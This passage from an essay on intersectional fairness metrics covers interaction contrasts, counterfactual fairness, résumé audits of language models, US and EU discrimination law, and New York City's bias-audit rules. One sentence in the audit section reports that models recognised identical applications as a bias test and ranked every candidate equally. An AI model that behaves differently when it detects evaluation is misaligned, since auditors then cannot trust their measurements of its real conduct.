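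They applied four metrics to the loan decisions: the worst-case ratio (subtracted from 1), a ratio between subgroups like the one in differential fairness, the ratio of each subgroup's rate to the overall rate, and the subgroup fairness violation. All four were lowest for the unbiased data and rose through the single-axis, intersectional and multiple datasets to their highest values for the compounded one. Strengthening either the separate effects or the interaction raised every metric. The results were broadly similar for a classifier trained on the data, though some metrics then showed bias even for the unbiased dataset.

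Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics cannot distinguish additive from interactive bias, and that the metrics respond more strongly to additive bias. The first conclusion is right, but the second is doubtful, partly because of how intersectional discrimination is defined.

That definition requires no overall gap by sex or by race. With four subgroups of equal size, this means that

Black women's rate + white women's rate = Black men's rate + white men's rate

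Black women's rate + Black men's rate = white women's rate + white men's rate

Adding the two equations shows that Black women must have the same rate as white men. On this definition, Black women can suffer purely intersectional discrimination only if white men suffer exactly as much. The definition fits the classifier that Kearns and colleagues imagined, which accepted only Black men and white women, but not an employer who turns away only Black women.

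Suppose that employer selects 25% of Black women and 50% of everyone else. The rates for women and for Black applicants both fall to 37.5%. This creates overall gaps by sex and by race, so the definitions classify it as compounded discrimination, as if the employer had also discriminated by race and by sex separately. Kanubala and Valera's own "intersectional" dataset has the same problem, because its only bias coefficient applies to Black women alone, which would normally create both gaps.

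The strength of the bias also differed between datasets. The coefficients for Black women added up to 1.75 in the multiple dataset, 2.00 in the intersectional one and 3.08 in the compounded one. Even equal coefficients would not guarantee equal gaps in loan approvals, because the bias also works through education and income. A higher score for one dataset may just mean that its gaps were larger.

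A fairer comparison would hold Black women's rate constant. Here are two programs with four equal subgroups:

| | Additive program | Interactive program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| White women | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Black men | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Black women | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | −0.30 |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Largest subgroup fairness violation | 0.038 | 0.056 |

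Both programs have the same worst-case ratio because it depends only on the highest and lowest rates. The subgroup fairness violation is larger for the interactive program, which is the opposite of what Kanubala and Valera found. So additive bias does not always produce the larger violation, and the order depends on how strong each bias is. The table still supports their main point, because nobody could tell from a worst-case ratio of 0.50 alone which program produced it.

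Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each metric so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. They took the near-zero scores for the unbiased data as evidence that the metrics do not raise false alarms. But after rescaling, those scores show only that the unbiased dataset scored lowest of the five.

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) similarly describes most AI research on intersectionality as following an "additive model". This description doesn't quite fit the metrics, because measuring Black women's selection rate directly does not assume that the rate is a sum of separate race and gender effects. But the metrics omit the comparison that would show whether it is.

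### Two hiring rules

An interaction can also decide whether a Black woman passes the but-for test, which Crenshaw criticised for protecting people with a single disadvantage. Consider two firms with equally qualified applicants:

| | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A rejects anyone who is Black or female | Hired | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
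| Firm B rejects only Black women | Hired | Hired | Hired | Rejected |

A Black woman's race and sex claims both fail the but-for test at Firm A, because changing one attribute would still leave the other as a ground for rejection. Both claims succeed at Firm B, where changing either attribute would have got her the job.

The interaction contrast is +1 at Firm A and −1 at Firm B. The but-for test fails Black women at Firm A, where the contrast is positive and they seem to do better than the sum predicts. They seem to do better because one ground for rejection already reduces their chances to zero, so a second cannot lower them further.

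Group averages have the opposite weakness. Firm A hires no women and no Black applicants, so it fails any test for sex or race. Firm B could pass both tests if few enough of its applicants are Black women. Single-axis thinking therefore leads to different mistakes with different methods, so an auditor who knows about fairness gerrymandering could still overlook the problem with the but-for test.

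Changing both attributes at once solves the problem at Firm A, because the firm would have hired the applicant if she had been a white man. But this comparison gives the same answer at Firm B, and it would detect no discrimination at a firm that rejected both Black women and white men. Only the full row of the table shows which rule a firm follows.

A rejected applicant rarely has that row. Lawford-Smith and Phelan describe a Black woman who faces a visibly unimpressed hiring committee of white men. The committee is sexist, but she cannot tell whether it is unimpressed because of sexism, racism, both or something else. It would treat her the same way in each case, so she needs evidence of how it treats other people.

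### Counterfactual fairness and causal models

In 2017 the computer scientist Matt Kusner, with Joshua Loftus and other colleagues, turned a version of the but-for question into a fairness metric called counterfactual fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would probably have been the same had her protected attribute been different:

P(selected if A had been a | X, A = a) = P(selected if A had been a′ | X, A = a)

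Here A is the protected attribute, a is a person's actual value, a′ is another possible value and X is everything else on their record. If A is race alone or sex alone, the metric counts Firm A's treatment of a Black woman as fair. It detects the discrimination only if A is the combination of race and sex, so that a′ can be "white man".

Testing for counterfactual fairness means changing not just the name on an application but also whatever else in the record would have differed if the person had been of a different race or sex. In *DeGraffenreid*, General Motors laid off its most recent hires. If someone had replaced a Black woman's name with a white man's and kept her hire date, the seniority rule would have given the same result. A test for counterfactual fairness would also involve asking when GM would have hired her if she had been a white man, which is much closer to what the plaintiffs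 wanted the court to ask.

Ke Yang, Joshua Loftus and Julia Stoyanovich applied this approach to rankings, such as lists of job candidates. They estimate the score each candidate would have had as a member of one reference subgroup and rank everyone by those scores. The person who builds the model also decides which effects of race and sex to remove. A moving company, for example, might treat the ability to lift heavy weights as a legitimate requirement even though it is related to sex.

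The results depend on the causal model. If the model includes separate effects of race and sex but no interaction, it cannot fully correct a penalty that applies only to Black women. Ferrara describes a method for estimating evaluators' biases that adds a parameter for each intersectional group that needs one. He recommends adding one when experts suspect a problem, or when a group's scores still look unusual after the method has estimated the separate biases. This is sensible, but it leaves interactions out until there is a reason to suspect them, and small groups are less likely to look unusual.

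Bright, Malinsky and Thompson wrote *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* (2016) to help social scientists who had trouble getting testable predictions from the literature on intersectionality. They proposed reading some of its typical claims as causal claims, which researchers can draw as graphs and check against data. A claim that Black women face a barrier nobody else faces then becomes a prediction about when a particular cause operates. This is more informative than a contrast of −0.35, which doesn't show how the gap arose.

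One objection is that nobody can adjust race and sex as separate causes, because nobody can change a woman's race and leave the rest of her life as it was. Lawford-Smith and Phelan also discuss philosophers who think the two are inseparable in a deeper sense. Elizabeth Spelman argued that no part of a white woman is a "woman part" without also being a "white part". Sara Bernstein argued that being a Black woman explains being Black and being a woman, rather than the reverse.

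If they are right, the interaction contrast subtracts effects that are not comparable. It uses white women's treatment to measure the effect of sexism alone, but white women face a particular kind of sexism. Crenshaw noted that feminists often said women were stereotyped as passive, although people did not see Black women that way. The penalty for seeming passive is then not part of what happens to Black women, so there is no reason to subtract it.

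This is a serious problem for models of whole lives, which have to estimate the schooling and jobs a Black woman would have had as a white man. It matters less for a hiring test, because an employer reacts to what he believes about an applicant, and a researcher can change those beliefs by changing the name on a résumé. The researcher can then compare how the employer reacts to four kinds of name, whether or not race and sex are separable in the people who have them. Names also suggest social class, however, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effects of race and sex.

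### Résumé audits of language models

Language models are convenient to test this way because researchers can give them the same résumé under as many names as they like. An, Huang and colleagues ran the experiment behind VoxDev's figures on Black men and published it in PNAS Nexus in 2025 as *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly chosen experience, education and skills, gave each a name that signalled race and sex, and had five models score them from 0 to 100.

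An and colleagues report these average scores from GPT-3.5 for 20 entry-level jobs, relative to white men:

| White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.22 | −0.30 | +0.38 |

The interaction contrast is 0.38 − 0.22 + 0.30 = +0.46 points. Being Black lowered a man's score by 0.30 points and raised a woman's by 0.16, and because these effects have opposite signs, the interaction would show up on any scale. When An and colleagues compared all Black candidates with all white ones, the gap was only 0.07 points and not significant at the 5% level. An audit by race alone would therefore have missed the penalty against Black men.

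Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, also found the worst results for Black men, but in a different kind of system, which ranked résumés by how well they matched a job description. According to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test*, the researchers used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions, and changed only the first names, using 120 in all. The University of Washington reports that the three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

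These percentages show how often a model preferred one group, not by how much, so they are hard to compare with An and colleagues' scores. The results for women also differ, since the models in An and colleagues' study favoured them, but both studies found a penalty for Black men.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) connects findings like this to the "gendered race prototype" hypothesis, the idea that people associate some races more with one sex than the other. If the typical Black person in a model's training text is a man, stereotypes about Black people may apply most strongly to Black men. Crenshaw likewise observed that courts treated Black men as the typical victims of racism. Being atypical left Black women without protection in court, but it might spare them part of the stereotype in a résumé screen. None of these audits tests that explanation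 directly.

Other audits have found different patterns. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which models gave advice about named people, and the advice was least favourable for Black women across 42 prompt templates. It also cites an audit of more than 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had 14 models answer yes or no to fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every later model favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, the reverse of what An and colleagues found. The two studies used different résumés, and An and colleagues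 asked for a score instead of a decision, so the direction of a model's bias may depend on the task.

The paper's separate tables for race and sex could hide an interaction like the one An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. But its design included all four subgroups for each posting, which is all that is needed to calculate the interaction contrast.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* tested for interactions. In two versions of Google's Gemini, the effect of sex differed significantly by race for well-qualified candidates for a human resources job. Differences that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time in one version and 3% in the other. These results were exploratory, like others in the paper, and chance could explain a few such findings.

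In a newer audit, *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) collected 17,280 ratings from 18 models of applications for credit, jobs and rented housing. The prompts explicitly stated each applicant's race, sex, age, citizenship and education. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating in all three settings, and Black women with degrees had the highest. The gaps were between 2.9 and 3.7 points out of 100.

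Chupilkin argues that broad comparisons by race or sex can miss the position of white men without degrees. The separate effects of sex, race and education, added together, are enough to explain why this group ranked last in hiring, without an interaction. On average, the models rated women 0.37 points higher than men, Black applicants 1.14 points higher than white applicants, and applicants with degrees 2.13 points higher than those without. These differences add up to 3.64 points, very close to the observed gap of 3.66 between Black women with degrees and white men without them.

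The match does not rule out interactions either, because comparing two groups that differ on every attribute cancels out the interactions between pairs of attributes. In An and colleagues' figures, the average advantage for women (0.45) minus the average penalty for Black candidates (0.07) equals Black women's lead over white men (0.38), even though the interaction is large. To detect the interaction, an auditor has to include Black men and white women in the comparison.

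Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, question how much any of these tests reveal. They sent five current models 40,726 requests containing applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first in a ranking helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic effect they could measure. When the applications in a ranking were otherwise identical, the models nearly always identified the task as a bias test, and they ranked every candidate equally.

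Their results are good evidence against large average racial biases in these five models, at least when names are the only cue. The evidence against interactions is weaker because the main test compared Black with white names, which could hide opposite effects for Black men and Black women, as it did for GPT-3.5.

### Harm that is only a sum

Crenshaw counted both additive harm, which she called double discrimination, and the harm that Black women suffer specifically as Black women. A metric that measured only interactions would miss the additive harm. For example, it would detect no discrimination by an employer that selected half of white men, a quarter of white women, a quarter of Black men and no Black women.

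An interaction test would also miss some harm that is not the sum of racism and sexism. The state courts that refused to presume Black women chaste did so in rape cases where the victim was a woman. Courts gave no equivalent instruction about men's chastity, so two of the four numbers the test compares do not exist. Crenshaw wrote of "the particular manner in which Black women are subordinated" in the same passage as "greater than the sum", which suggests that she meant a difference in kind as well as in amount.

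The interaction contrast is therefore a poor definition of intersectional unfairness. An auditor should first ask how badly each subgroup does, and a large gap is a reason for concern whether or not it equals the sum of the single-axis effects. The contrast is more useful afterwards, for working out what to fix.

The two programs each select 60% of white men and 30% of Black women. A developer could raise every woman's chance of selection until the averages for women and men are equal, and then do the same for Black applicants. Each correction would be 15 percentage points in both programs. In the additive program, all four subgroups would end up at 60%. In the interactive program, white women and Black men would end up at 75% and Black women at 60%. Separate tests for race and sex would then show no gap in the interactive program, even though Black women would still be 15 points behind white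 women and Black men.

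## Combined categories in current law and required audits

The federal appeals courts that cover Texas, California and Colorado have all rejected the trial judge's reasoning in *DeGraffenreid* and let plaintiffs combine protected attributes in one claim. The main difficulty there is now proving the claim. *Lam's Legacy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled directly on whether plaintiffs can combine attributes.

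### Suing over a combination

Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, worked for a nonprofit agency in Texas from 1967 until it fired her in 1974. Every promotion she sought went to a man or a non-Black woman. The last one went to a Black man, which the trial judge took as proof that race had played no part. The judge also found no sex discrimination, partly because women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory jobs.

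The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). It read the "or" in Title VII's list of protected characteristics as covering any or all of them. It also relied on the "sex-plus" cases, in which an employer mistreats only women who have some further characteristic. In the best known of these, *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company hired fathers of pre-school children but not mothers. The Supreme Court treated this as sex discrimination. The Fifth Circuit thought it would be illogical to protect mothers of small children but not Black women, since Title VII also forbids race discrimination. It held that an employer's fair treatment of Black men and white women was "irrelevant" to whether the employer discriminated against Black women.

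Jefferies did not win her promotion. The court sent the combined claim back to the trial judge and upheld the ruling that her dismissal was not discriminatory. Judge Randall, who wrote the opinion, disagreed with her two colleagues about the combined claim. She explained in a footnote that the earlier cases did not settle how to treat evidence about white women and Black men when both grounds are protected, because the "plus" in those cases was a neutral factor such as having children. She wanted a trial judge to work through that problem first.

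It is also unclear how sex-plus reasoning applies to someone with more than one "plus". In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial judge in Washington allowed only one, fearing that claims would otherwise multiply without limit. The *DeGraffenreid* judge had a similar worry about permutations, but applied it to combining even two categories.

The Ninth Circuit went further in 1994, in a case brought by Maivân Clech Lâm, a woman of Vietnamese and French parentage. She had applied to run the Pacific Asian legal studies programme at the University of Hawaii's law school and became a finalist, but the faculty cancelled the search. A colleague testified that a senior professor who opposed her was biased against women and Asians. The district judge ruled for the university without a trial, partly because the school had shown interest in an Asian man and later offered the job to a white woman.

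Judge Reinhardt, writing for the Ninth Circuit, objected that this approach tried "to bisect a person's identity". Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women share, so the school could have welcomed both groups and still discriminated against Lâm. The opinion cited Crenshaw, and its footnote on evidence answers part of Judge Randall's question. An employer cannot defend itself against a Black woman's claim by showing that it treated Black men well, but she can use evidence that it treated them badly.

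This makes sense for the two hiring rules compared earlier. If a firm rejects only Black women, its good treatment of Black men doesn't show that it treats Black women fairly. Bad treatment of Black men is evidence of a rule that also excludes Black women when the firm rejects anyone who is Black or female. "Irrelevant" is too strong, though, because an employer that promotes many Black men is less likely to be hostile to all Black people. The footnote would have helped Tommie Moore, who could not use figures for women and Black employees in general, but the court did not need it to decide Lâm's case.

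In 2020, the Tenth Circuit extended combined claims to sex and age. Affinity Gaming had bought a Colorado casino and laid off many of its staff in January 2013, while advertising 59 vacancies. Eight women and a man sued, all aged 40 or over. The women claimed under Title VII that the company had discriminated against older women, although a separate statute covers age.

In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, LLC* (2020), Judge Lucero held that an older woman can sue under Title VII if her employer would have kept her if she had been a man of similar age. She does not have to show that the employer treated older women worse as a group, which helps a plaintiff with too few similar colleagues to establish a statistical pattern. The opinion cited Crenshaw and an experiment with 40,000 job applications that found more age discrimination against older women than against older men. The EEOC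 filed a brief supporting the women.

The court revived the women's disparate impact claim but upheld the dismissal of their intentional sex discrimination claim because they had not alleged enough facts about sex. They still had to do so even though the law let them combine two grounds.

California's SB 1137 (2024) amended the state's main civil rights laws on employment, housing, education and businesses to cover "any combination" of protected characteristics. Earlier drafts also referred to an "intersection" of characteristics (CalMatters, 2024). Legislators removed that word from the definitions but kept a finding in which they credit Crenshaw and state their intent to recognise intersectionality.

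The bill is worded as a declaration of existing law, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Discrimination claims* (2024) also presents it as a clarification. It therefore mostly saves plaintiffs from arguing about whether a combined claim exists. In practice, it helps older women more than federal law does, because California's employment statute covers both sex and age.

### Why these claims still fail

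According to *Lam's Legacy*, workers who allege discrimination on combined grounds lose 96% of their cases, compared with 73% for those who allege a single ground. Some of the difference may come from weaker cases, since a worker with little evidence of any particular motive has a reason to list every ground that might apply. But *Lam's Legacy* also found that some Ninth Circuit judges kept separating race from sex despite the 1994 ruling.

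Other judges there have followed it. In *Anthony v. County of Sacramento*, a Black woman's colleagues had subjected her to racist and sexist abuse, some of which was both racist and sexist. The judge rejected the county's argument that she had to prove racial and sexual harassment separately. In *White v. Disbrow*, an employer argued that it could not have discriminated against a Black man based on sex because it had chosen a white man. The judge rejected that argument too, so the principle also protects Black men.

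Even a court that accepts a combined claim needs proof that discrimination affected the decision. Lâm applied to the law school again in 1989, and no committee member put her on a list of candidates. After a trial, the judge found that members resented her earlier complaints and that one had difficulty dealing with women, but that each had honestly thought her less qualified than others. The Ninth Circuit let this finding stand. It observed in her case that personal dislike and factional disputes are lawful reasons not to hire someone, and that they are hard to distinguish from prejudice.

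Claims that span two statutes face an additional problem. Suppose the casino had dismissed everyone who was either female or over 40. An older woman would fail the but-for test for sex, because the casino had dismissed older men too. Title VII also lets her argue that sex was a motivating factor, but an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway owes no damages. The age statute doesn't allow the motivating-factor argument, since the Supreme Court held in 2009 that age must be a but-for cause. On a strict reading, she could prove bias on both grounds and still collect no damages. National Law Review notes that federal courts have mostly been sceptical of sex-plus-age claims.

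In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, against 80% of white candidates. The employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones and argued that the final result was fair. The Supreme Court ruled that the final result did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects each person who failed it. The same reasoning suggests that an employer cannot answer a Black woman's claim by pointing to the number of Black men it hired.

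### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a law requiring an intersectional metric. Since July 2023, employers and employment agencies in New York City have needed an independent audit from the past year before using certain hiring or promotion software. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in CIO Dive). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

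Under this definition, an employer can easily avoid an audit by changing the weights it gives its hiring criteria. An employer that gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 30% to an interview and 30% to references needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it no longer needs one, even though the score still has a large effect on the decision.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the fourteen combinations of the two. An audit of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier screening example would therefore have to report Black women's impact ratio of 0.42 as well as the reassuring ratios for women (0.87) and Black applicants (0.85).

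If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses each category's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity among the highest scores. If half the Black women score above the median but none is in the top tenth, their scoring rate looks normal, even though an employer who interviews only the top tenth would interview no Black women.

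The rule covers race, ethnicity and sex but not age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law in practice, calls the audits "disparate impact" studies because they measure only that one kind of bias for a narrow set of groups. People whose race or sex is unknown appear only as a total. In the department's worked example, that total is 250, which is more than the number of Black women.

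### The 2% exception

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The department's example has 2,571 applicants, so any category with 51 or fewer qualifies. These are some of its figures:

| | Applicants | Share of total | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 412 | 16.0% | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
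| Black men | 226 | 8.8% | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Black women | 164 | 6.4% | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The only ratio below four fifths in the example is the one for Native American women. So few Native Americans applied that the auditor could leave out both that ratio and the one for Native Americans in the table for race.

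There is a reasonable case for excluding such a small group. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. Even if Native American women's true selection rate were the same as white men's, the tool would select seven or fewer of the 17 about a quarter of the time. The rule also limits how much an auditor can hide, because the published summary must give the reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants and their selection rate. A reader can still calculate the ratio by dividing 41.2 by 52.2.

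However, a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a category of 1,900 people, even though its selection rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. In the department's other example, which has only 168 applicants, the auditor must include a category of four people because they make up 2.4% of the total. One decision changes that category's selection rate by 25 percentage points. A minimum number of people, or a margin of error beside every ratio, would work better.

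A company may also rely on an audit that pools several employers' records, provided it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. Pooling employers can dilute one employer's results, just as combining subgroups can dilute one subgroup's, so the ratio for Black women could look acceptable even if one of the employers had selected no Black women.

### No pass mark and few published audits

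The rule uses the impact ratio from the federal Uniform Guidelines but not their four-fifths threshold. In the department's example with 168 applicants, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and Local Law 144 would not stop the employer from using the tool. The employer has to publish the figure, which a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination suit under other laws.

Employers with bad audit results have a reason not to publish them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices about automated tools. Most of the published audits met the four-fifths standard, and the researchers suspected that employers were withholding worse ones. They suggested that lawyers may advise a company that ignoring the law is less risky than producing evidence that could be used against it in a discrimination suit. Fines are at most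 $1,500 per violation, though they can accumulate daily.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not hire in New York or may not use a covered tool, and others may have decided that their software does not influence decisions enough to be covered. An outsider usually cannot tell which explanation applies.

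The city has not been much better at finding violations. The State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. Applicants often do not know that software is screening them, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This makes them unlikely to complain, so complaints are a poor basis for enforcement.

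In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the law would still not require employers to act on the results.

### Europe

The European Union's highest court rejected a claim of discrimination based on age and sexual orientation combined in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a lecturer, had lived with his male partner for more than 30 years. His pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, so no gay employee born before 1951 could have met the condition. Older straight employees could have married in time, and younger gay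 employees could still form civil partnerships before 60.

The court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation, since EU law let Ireland decide when to recognise same-sex couples and did not require retroactive recognition. It found no unlawful age discrimination either, because EU law allows pension schemes to set age limits. It then held that a combination of two grounds cannot create unlawful discrimination if there is none on either ground alone. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had recommended the opposite. The decision resembles the trial ruling in *DeGraffenreid*, although here the outcome depended largely on the exceptions for pensions and marital status.

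The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 was the first EU law to define intersectional discrimination, which it describes as discrimination based on sex combined with one or more other protected grounds. Courts may consider such discrimination when they set compensation, and authorities may treat it as an aggravating factor when they set penalties. But the directive concerns pay, and the combination must include sex, so it would not have helped Parris, whose claim combined age and sexual orientation.

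The directive also states that the definition creates no duty to collect data on grounds other than sex. A large employer must report the pay gap between women and men but not the gap for women from an ethnic minority. These women may have a recognised claim but no figures to support it. New York's law requires figures for combined categories but does not make a low ratio unlawful. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law. The Dutch government announced in 2025 that it would miss this deadline and was aiming for January 2027.

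The EU's AI Act treats software for recruitment and promotion as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under strict safeguards. The Act does not specify a metric, a threshold or a list of subgroups. After *Parris*, a developer might argue that a bias against older gay applicants is not "prohibited" discrimination, though the reference to fundamental rights is broader. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

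Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would let someone claim direct discrimination based on a combination of two characteristics from a list of seven, but no government has brought it into force. The provision would address a difficulty shown in *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), where the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal could not find for an Asian woman without considering the evidence on race and on sex separately. In 2011, the government dropped plans to bring section 14 into force, citing the cost to business. The Labour Party promised stronger protection against dual discrimination in its 2024 manifesto.

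Bringing section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 into force would do little about discrimination by most hiring software. The section covers only direct discrimination, whereas a program that unintentionally screens out Black women usually raises a question of indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. The section also combines only two characteristics, so a disabled Black woman would have to leave out her race, sex or disability.

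### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

While some states and the EU were recognising combined claims, the US federal government was abandoning disparate impact, the legal theory that best fits algorithmic hiring. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allows. In September, the EEOC told its staff to close its open disparate impact complaints. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department's 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines and the EEOC's move to rescind its interpretive part of them continued this policy.

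The order's main argument is that disparate impact creates a nearly irrebuttable presumption of discrimination whenever groups have different results, and that employers then balance their workforces by race to avoid being sued, which is itself discriminatory. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that this can happen. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the white and Hispanic firefighters who did well.

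Intersectional metrics make the worry more serious, because an employer who tracks fourteen categories will see more gaps than one who tracks two. But the order exaggerates the legal risk, because an employer can still defend a practice as necessary for the job. *Ricci* itself limits what employers can do out of fear of a lawsuit.

The main objection to the retreat is that it leaves unintended discrimination largely to private lawsuits. A rejected applicant can still sue, but without an EEOC investigation she has to find the money and data herself. This probably does the most harm to plaintiffs who need figures for a small subgroup.

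A second executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* from July 2025, mentions intersectionality. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its introduction says that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" in AI includes building in concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order does not define intersectionality, and the word does not appear in the two principles that vendors must follow. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write those principles into their contracts.

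The order's stated concern is accuracy. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the order would push developers to abandon efforts to reduce bias. That is a plausible side effect, since a company that wants federal contracts may avoid anything labelled intersectional. But the order does not forbid developers to measure how a model treats Black women. Its examples of what it opposes also include discrimination by race or sex, which a developer can hardly rule out without testing. The order does not regulate private employers' hiring software.

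### Who can still sue over hiring software

Despite the federal retreat, applicants can still sue under Title VII for intentional discrimination or disparate impact. If they win a disparate impact claim, they can recover lost pay but not the additional damages available for intentional discrimination.

Software vendors may be liable as well as employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday after employers that used its system rejected him more than 100 times. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed his case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Mobley also alleges discrimination by race and disability, but only the age claim was extended to other applicants. A program that rejected older Black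 applicants at the highest rate would therefore face its largest challenge over age alone.

California's rules on automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025. Together with SB 1137, they give Californians a firmer basis for challenging software that disadvantages people who belong to a particular combination of groups. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's requirements for employers as increasingly complex. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they did not intend it.

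In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination on the ground that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects. The task force can sue, but only a court or Congress can override a state law.

Ending the Uniform Guidelines would not remove the impact ratio from New York City's audits, because the city wrote it into its own rule. But the rule takes its race and sex categories from a form on which employers report the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC. If the federal government changed or abolished that form, the city might have to decide for itself which combinations of race and sex an auditor must count.

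## Can intersectionality be formalised and stay critical?

An auditor can meet New York City's requirements by calculating an impact ratio for each of fourteen combined categories. Some critics think that even a complete and accurate table would leave out most of what Crenshaw objected to. Defenders of the metrics reply that a table doesn't have to contain a theory of racism and sexism, and that plaintiffs such as Tommie Moore suffered because courts let them use too few statistics.

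### Weaknesses inherited from discrimination law

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argues that research on fair algorithms has copied three weaknesses from US discrimination law. The first is the search for a culprit. In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman complained that courts treated discrimination as the misconduct of particular people. A plaintiff had to connect her injury to a blameworthy perpetrator, so the law could not address conditions that nobody in particular had caused. Hoffmann thinks computer scientists have replaced the bad actor with "bad data" or a "bad algorithm". They correct the faulty dataset or the design team's blind spot but leave the surrounding conditions alone.

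The second weakness is a focus on disadvantage, usually along one axis at a time. Hoffmann calls Kearns and colleagues' search across many subgroups an improvement, but an insufficient one, because intersectionality is about how institutions create social categories and rank the people in them. Looking only at who does badly also leaves everyone else's advantages unexamined.

The third is a narrow focus on certain goods, mainly rights, opportunities and money. Hoffmann's counterexample comes from Safiya Noble, who found that Google searches for "black girls" returned explicit and degrading results. Nobody lost a job or a loan, but Hoffmann sees the results as an attack on people's dignity and doubts that compensation or a small change to the search engine could make up for it.

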